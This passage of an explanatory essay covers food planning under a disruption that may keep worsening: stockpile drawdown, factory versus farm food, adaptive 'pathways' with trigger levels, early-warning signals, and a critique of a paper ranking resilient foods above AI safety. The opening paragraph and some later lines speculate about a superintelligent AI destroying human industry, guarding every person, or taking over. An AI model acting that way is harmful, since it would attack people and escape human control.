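Some preparations could also make people look more dangerous to an AI. The tournament forecasters expect an AI to ignore remote tribes because they are harmless, but a country with enough heavy industry to build hundreds of protein factories could make weapons or computers. An AI that feared a rival superintelligence would have more reason to destroy that industry than a village's fields. One reply to Soares was that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person and stay safe without destroying anything. A weaker AI could not rely on such guards, and people living on potatoes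 and seaweed might then be safer than people who depended on large factories.

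## How should a food plan change if conditions may keep worsening?

In the first months of a food crisis, a government might not know whether conditions will recover, stay bad or get worse. If recovery is certain, planners can use up whatever they need to keep people fed until then. Otherwise, they need to save some food, money and construction capacity for the next change, even though people would eat better now if they didn't.

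### How fast to use the stores

With no recovery date, planners could decide how much food to hold back from the lead time of the next food source. Suppose a country's farms still supply 60 per cent of its food, and a first protein plant takes 28.8 months to build, as Richards estimates. Covering the other 40 per cent until the plant opens takes

28.8 months × 0.40 ≈ 11.5 months of normal food

The country has to start building before its stocks fall below that amount. If the next source took only ten months, four months of food would be enough. Both figures would be higher if harvests were still falling.

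Planners could make the rest last by releasing a fixed share of what remains each year. Releasing a quarter a year leaves 42 per cent of it after three years and 24 per cent after five, so rations shrink gradually instead of stopping suddenly. But if farms recovered in the fourth year, people would have gone hungry to save grain they turned out not to need.

Larger food stocks would make this choice easier, but in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues consider them a poor main defence. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive and would take too long to help if a disaster came soon. Filling the stores quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

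### Fields or factories

Food from factories costs much more than food from fields. Based on Richards's figures for the United States, protein plants would cost about $1,600 per person to build and $390 per person per year to run. If a hectare of wheat sells for $1,000 and feeds 15 people for a year, the wheat costs about $70 per person at the farm gate.

Factories are a better investment if farming will not recover, provided they keep working, because their construction cost is spread over more years. If people need the factories for only three years, construction adds about $530 per person per year, for a total of $920. Over 20 years, it adds only $80, for a total of $470.

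In a rising disruption, a factory has to withstand conditions at the end of its working life, not just the present level as in a lasting step. By the useful-life formula, a plant that took 29 months to build and had to run for five years would need a design margin of about 170 if the disruption doubled every year. Few designs could manage that, so planners might do better with cheaper food sources they could build and replace quickly.

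Even a well-sealed factory is vulnerable to rises in gas and electricity prices. Potatoes need much less of either, but they need land. A country that invested in both factories and potatoes would be less likely to lose all its food at once.

### A choice between two food sources

In an example with invented numbers, a government has a fixed budget to feed 4 million people who would otherwise starve. It could buy a cheap food source that feeds all of them but fails when the disruption reaches four times today's level. For the same money, an expensive source would feed only 2 million but withstand 32 times today's level. Either would take a year to build, and stored food would feed everyone until then.

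The disruption might fade, so that farms recover after four years. It might instead stay at today's level, or double every year until it levels off at 20 times today's. The table shows how much food each source would supply over ten years, in millions of person-years. One person-year is enough food for one person for a year.

| What the disruption does | Cheap source | Expensive source |
|---|---:|---:|
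| Fades | 12 | 6 |
| Holds | 36 | 18 |
| Grows, then levels off | 4 | 18 |

If F, H and G are the chances that the disruption fades, holds or grows, the cheap source supplies more food on average when

6F + 18H > 14G

If the disruption has a 70 per cent chance of fading, a 20 per cent chance of holding steady and a 10 per cent chance of growing, the cheap source feeds an average of 16 million person-years and the expensive one 9.6 million. If the chances are 20, 20 and 60 per cent, the averages are 12 million for the cheap source and 15.6 million for the expensive one. The expensive source becomes the better choice when the chance of growth passes 30 per cent if the only alternative is fading, or 56 per cent if the only alternative is holding steady. The second threshold is higher because the cheap source would feed twice as many people as the expensive one for nine years if the disruption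 held steady.

But people who are fed for one year can still starve the year after, so the next table shows how many would still be alive after ten years. It also adds two plans that use both sources.

| Plan | Survivors if the disruption fades or holds | Survivors if it grows | Average with a 40% chance of growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cheap | 4 million | 0 | 2.4 million |
| All expensive | 2 million | 2 million | 2.0 million |
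| Half the money on each | 3 million | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| Half on cheap now, then decide after a year | 4 million | 1 million | 2.8 million |

Under the last plan, the government spends the other half of its money on the expensive source if the disruption has doubled after a year, and on more of the cheap source if it has not. This gives the best average unless the chance of growth is above two thirds. A government that mainly wanted to avoid losing everyone might choose the expensive source even if the chance of growth were lower, because that source saves 2 million people in every case.

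Waiting works here only because the government has enough stored food to feed 2 million people for an extra year while it finds out what is happening. The expensive source also has to be quick to build. If it took two years to build, it would open a year after the cheap one failed.

### Planning the switches in advance

Dutch water planners face a slower version of this problem because they do not know how fast the sea will rise or how much fresh water people will need. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) proposed a method for planning a sequence of actions without committing to all of them at the start.

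Planners first set a goal, such as having a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They list possible actions and estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting the goal. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", which comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. Planners then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with a line for each action and stations where they could change to another. Finally, they choose what to do now, which options to keep open for later, and which measurements should trigger a switch.

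Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands in dry periods. They estimated that the current policy would work for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres in spring would work until 2050 to 2060 with existing infrastructure. Raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100, but would need costly construction and damage shallow-water habitats. The plan therefore starts with more flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. The country would not need the large rise before about 2080, but the government could restrict building around the lake now so that it could still raise the level later.

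A food plan could keep options open in a similar way. Building one protein plant early would give engineers experience and shorten the lead time for later plants. Governments could also reserve sites and gas supplies.

Builders have to start the next food source one lead time before the current one fails. If the current source works until the disruption reaches m times today's level, the next one takes L months to build, and the disruption doubles every T months, then

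trigger level = m / 2^(L/T)

Suppose m is 4 and the disruption doubles every 12 months. For a source that takes ten months to build, the trigger is 2.2 times today's level. For a protein plant that an experienced team can build in 22.4 months, the trigger is 1.1 times today's level, so the team has to start almost at once. For a country's first plant, the trigger is below today's level, so its builders are already too late.

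The Dutch example is only an illustration, and its dates assume that conditions change at a steady rate. New calculations moved the current policy's sell-by date from about 30 years to about 50. An error of that size matters little when planners have decades to correct it, but in an economy that doubled every year, even a one-year error could leave people without food.

### Signals that conditions will keep getting worse

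*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes measurements of outside conditions, such as sea level, from measurements of how well a plan is working, such as flood damage. Outside conditions often give an earlier warning because they are closer to the cause and fewer other things affect them. Damage may convince officials more, but it can come too late.

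For food, failed harvests and missed recoveries are measurements of damage. Suppose planners start with a 20 per cent belief that farming will not recover. If the disruption is temporary, they expect each harvest to have a 50 per cent chance of recovering. After n harvests without a recovery, their belief that farming will not recover should be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ)

This gives 33 per cent after one missed recovery, 50 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three. By then, a disruption that doubled every year would be eight times as large. Planners also cannot tell from missed recoveries alone whether conditions are steady or still worsening, so they would need other signals too.

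| What planners could measure | Temporary shock | Lasting step | Rising disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the damage, such as soot | Shrinks | Stays the same | Grows |
| Energy use by automated industry | No lasting growth | Levels off | Keeps doubling |
| Farmland lost to industry | Little, or soon returned | Lost once | More every year |
| Harvests | Recover, perhaps late | Stay low | Keep falling |

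Land conversion is easy to see from satellites, but the early figures could look harmless. If solar panels covered 1 per cent of a country's farmland and the area doubled every year, about two thirds of the farmland would be left after five years, but all of it would be gone before the end of the seventh. Planners should therefore watch the growth rate as well as the total area converted.

Any signal can produce a false alarm. Energy use in deserts might double several times without affecting food, or a bad winter might delay a real recovery. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest combining several measurements and choosing ones that officials will trust. Some people involved in the Dutch programme doubted that it needed a separate warning system, because it already updated its plans every six years. An economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold between those updates.

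### What food models leave out

Planners could use computer models to test these triggers, but most existing models are poorly suited to this. Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger (2025), in *Getting into the doughnut*, checked eight models of the food system for features that affect how crises spread. None could simulate how new risks emerge as people and companies react to one another. In a crisis, for example, governments may ban exports and households may hoard food, which makes shortages worse.

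Four of the eight models calculate how supply and demand settle into a new balance. Such models can miss the period of adjustment, when people may be most vulnerable. A continuing disruption might also never allow a new balance. Another model follows the effects of broken transport links, but only in Tanzania and for one to four weeks. Paulus and colleagues conclude that existing models are not equipped to simulate how the global food system would behave in a crisis that spreads through it, whether it began with one shock or several.

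Other research has similar gaps. According to *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026), studies of food supply shocks generally use data from past shocks or simulate how localised ones spread. But there has never been a fast worldwide disruption that kept growing, and when a shock is localised, other regions can still help.

Because models will always miss something, Paulus and colleagues recommend making shocks less likely as well as preparing for them.

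### When to restrain the cause

Suppose the government in the two-source example could cap the disruption at three times today's level. The cheap source would then keep working in every case, and all 4 million people would survive. With a 40 per cent chance of growth, the cap would raise the average number of survivors from 2.8 million under the best food plan to 4 million. It would also protect other food sources and people's health.

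Adaptation is clearly failing when each new food source lasts for less time than the one before, or would be obsolete before it opened. But governments should not wait for those signs before restraining the industry, because laws and treaties also take time. If the industry doubles every year, each year of delay leaves twice as much of it to control. Restraint also becomes impossible if people lose power to AI systems. It would be one of the first options to close on a pathways map, so governments would have to pursue it while they were still building food sources.

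### Is resilient food a better buy than AI safety?

Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on resilient foods with spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. They measured how much each dollar would add to the long-term value of humanity's future. In simplified form, the benefit of preparing for nuclear war is

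chance of war per year × share of the future's value lost × share of that loss prevented × years the preparation lasts

Their survey-based model has average inputs of about 0.6 per cent, 42 per cent, 30 per cent and 20 years. Multiplying them gives 1.5 per cent of the future's value for around $100 million. The full calculation also includes smaller food shortages and draws 32,000 random sets of inputs from plausible ranges to show how uncertain the result is.

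The researchers estimated the risk of an AGI catastrophe, which averages about 5 per cent, and how much each additional safety researcher would reduce it. They assumed that other donors would already have spent $3 billion on AGI safety. The table shows how many times more cost-effective resilient foods were than AGI safety in the model, with the estimated probability that they were more cost-effective in brackets.

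| Spending on resilient foods | Survey-based inputs | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average of $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3–4 times (93%) |

The percentages reflect only the uncertainty in the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the model itself and about the distant future is very large and considerably lowers their overall confidence.

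The survey is weak evidence. ALLFED sent it to 32 researchers and received eight replies, two of them from co-authors of the paper. Four of the eight came from people affiliated with ALLFED, which could benefit from the conclusion. Sandberg, a co-author, chose the second set of inputs himself. He estimated that a nuclear war would destroy 7 per cent of the future's value, while the survey's estimate was 42 per cent.

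The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the paper, with overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, who gave the lowest rating, thought it was premature to move money from AI safety to food on this evidence. He argued that the paper should have compared each with doing nothing, since food preparation can look good merely because the case for AI safety is poor. He also criticised the paper for not discounting future costs and benefits, and called the $86 million cost of preparation "prima facie absurd" given how much of the harm from a nuclear war it was supposed to prevent.

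Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They said Sandberg had not seen the survey-based inputs when he chose his own. They also said they wanted more money for food without reducing funding for AI safety.

If the risk of an AGI catastrophe were 50 per cent instead of 5, AI safety would look ten times as cost-effective. Resilient foods would still be the better use of the next dollar, but not of the 100 millionth. If AGI also arrived within five years and made food preparations obsolete, the survey-based estimate of their advantage for the next dollar would fall from 400 times to about 10 times. With Sandberg's inputs, which have preparations lasting about 75 years, the advantage would roughly disappear.

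### What if food preparations affected AI?

The paper treats the two risks as if they occurred in "two separate universes". An earlier version of the model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, links them in one way, by including the possibility that a food disaster would lead people to build AGI with worse values. But in both versions, food preparation doesn't affect the risk of an AGI catastrophe, and AI doesn't affect the food supply.

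A famine might weaken the governments that regulate AI, or make desperate countries hand more decisions to machines. Suppose a nuclear war would raise the risk of an AGI catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent. With a 12 per cent chance of war over 20 years, preparation that prevented 30 per cent of this effect would add

0.12 × 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.2 per cent

of the future's value. This is about an eighth of the 1.5 per cent in the main calculation, and the survey answers may already include some of it. A war could also delay AGI by destroying chip factories, which might give researchers more time to make it safe.

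Food preparations could make governments and companies more willing to take risks with AI. Denkenberger and colleagues consider this moral hazard for nuclear war. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent after scientists warned of nuclear winter and before the Cold War ended. From this decline, the researchers estimate that a food backup would lose about 1 per cent of its benefit by making countries less cautious, though they use an average of 4 per cent in the survey-based model.

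Nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. If the risk of an AGI catastrophe is 5 per cent, food preparations would have to raise it by about 30 per cent, to 6.5 per cent, to cancel the survey-based benefit. With Sandberg's inputs, an increase of about 10 per cent would be enough. A modest plan for volcanic winters seems unlikely to raise the risk that much. A promise that people could still eat however much industry expanded might be more dangerous, especially if it were false.

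Feeding people after a takeover would add little long-term value by the paper's measure, because survivors might never regain control of their future. But it could still save many people alive today, which is a separate reason to prepare.

### Preparing for temporary shocks anyway

The case for some food preparation does not depend on AI or on the distant future. A large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or bad weather on several continents could suddenly cut world food production by about 10 per cent. The chance of such a shortfall is 3 per cent a year under one set of inputs and 0.9 per cent under the other, or about 26 and 9 per cent over ten years. An earlier study cited by Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that preparing for these shortfalls would save lives at a cost of $0.20 to $400 each. At that cost, preparation would justify money from ordinary aid budgets.

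Bates asked why companies would not supply resilient foods on their own if they could sell them at prices poor people could afford. This is a good objection to the lowest cost estimates. Protein from gas costs several times as much as wheat in normal years, so in a mild shortage poor families might need subsidies to buy it. But companies have little reason to pay for emergency plans, trade agreements or seed trials that may go unused for decades, so governments would still have to fund those.

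A government would waste some of this money if AI soon made food disasters easy to survive, or killed everyone. But a trial protein plant and tested stocks of cool-tolerant seed would help if a volcanic eruption struck next year, and would also shorten lead times if an AI economy later began to crowd out farms.
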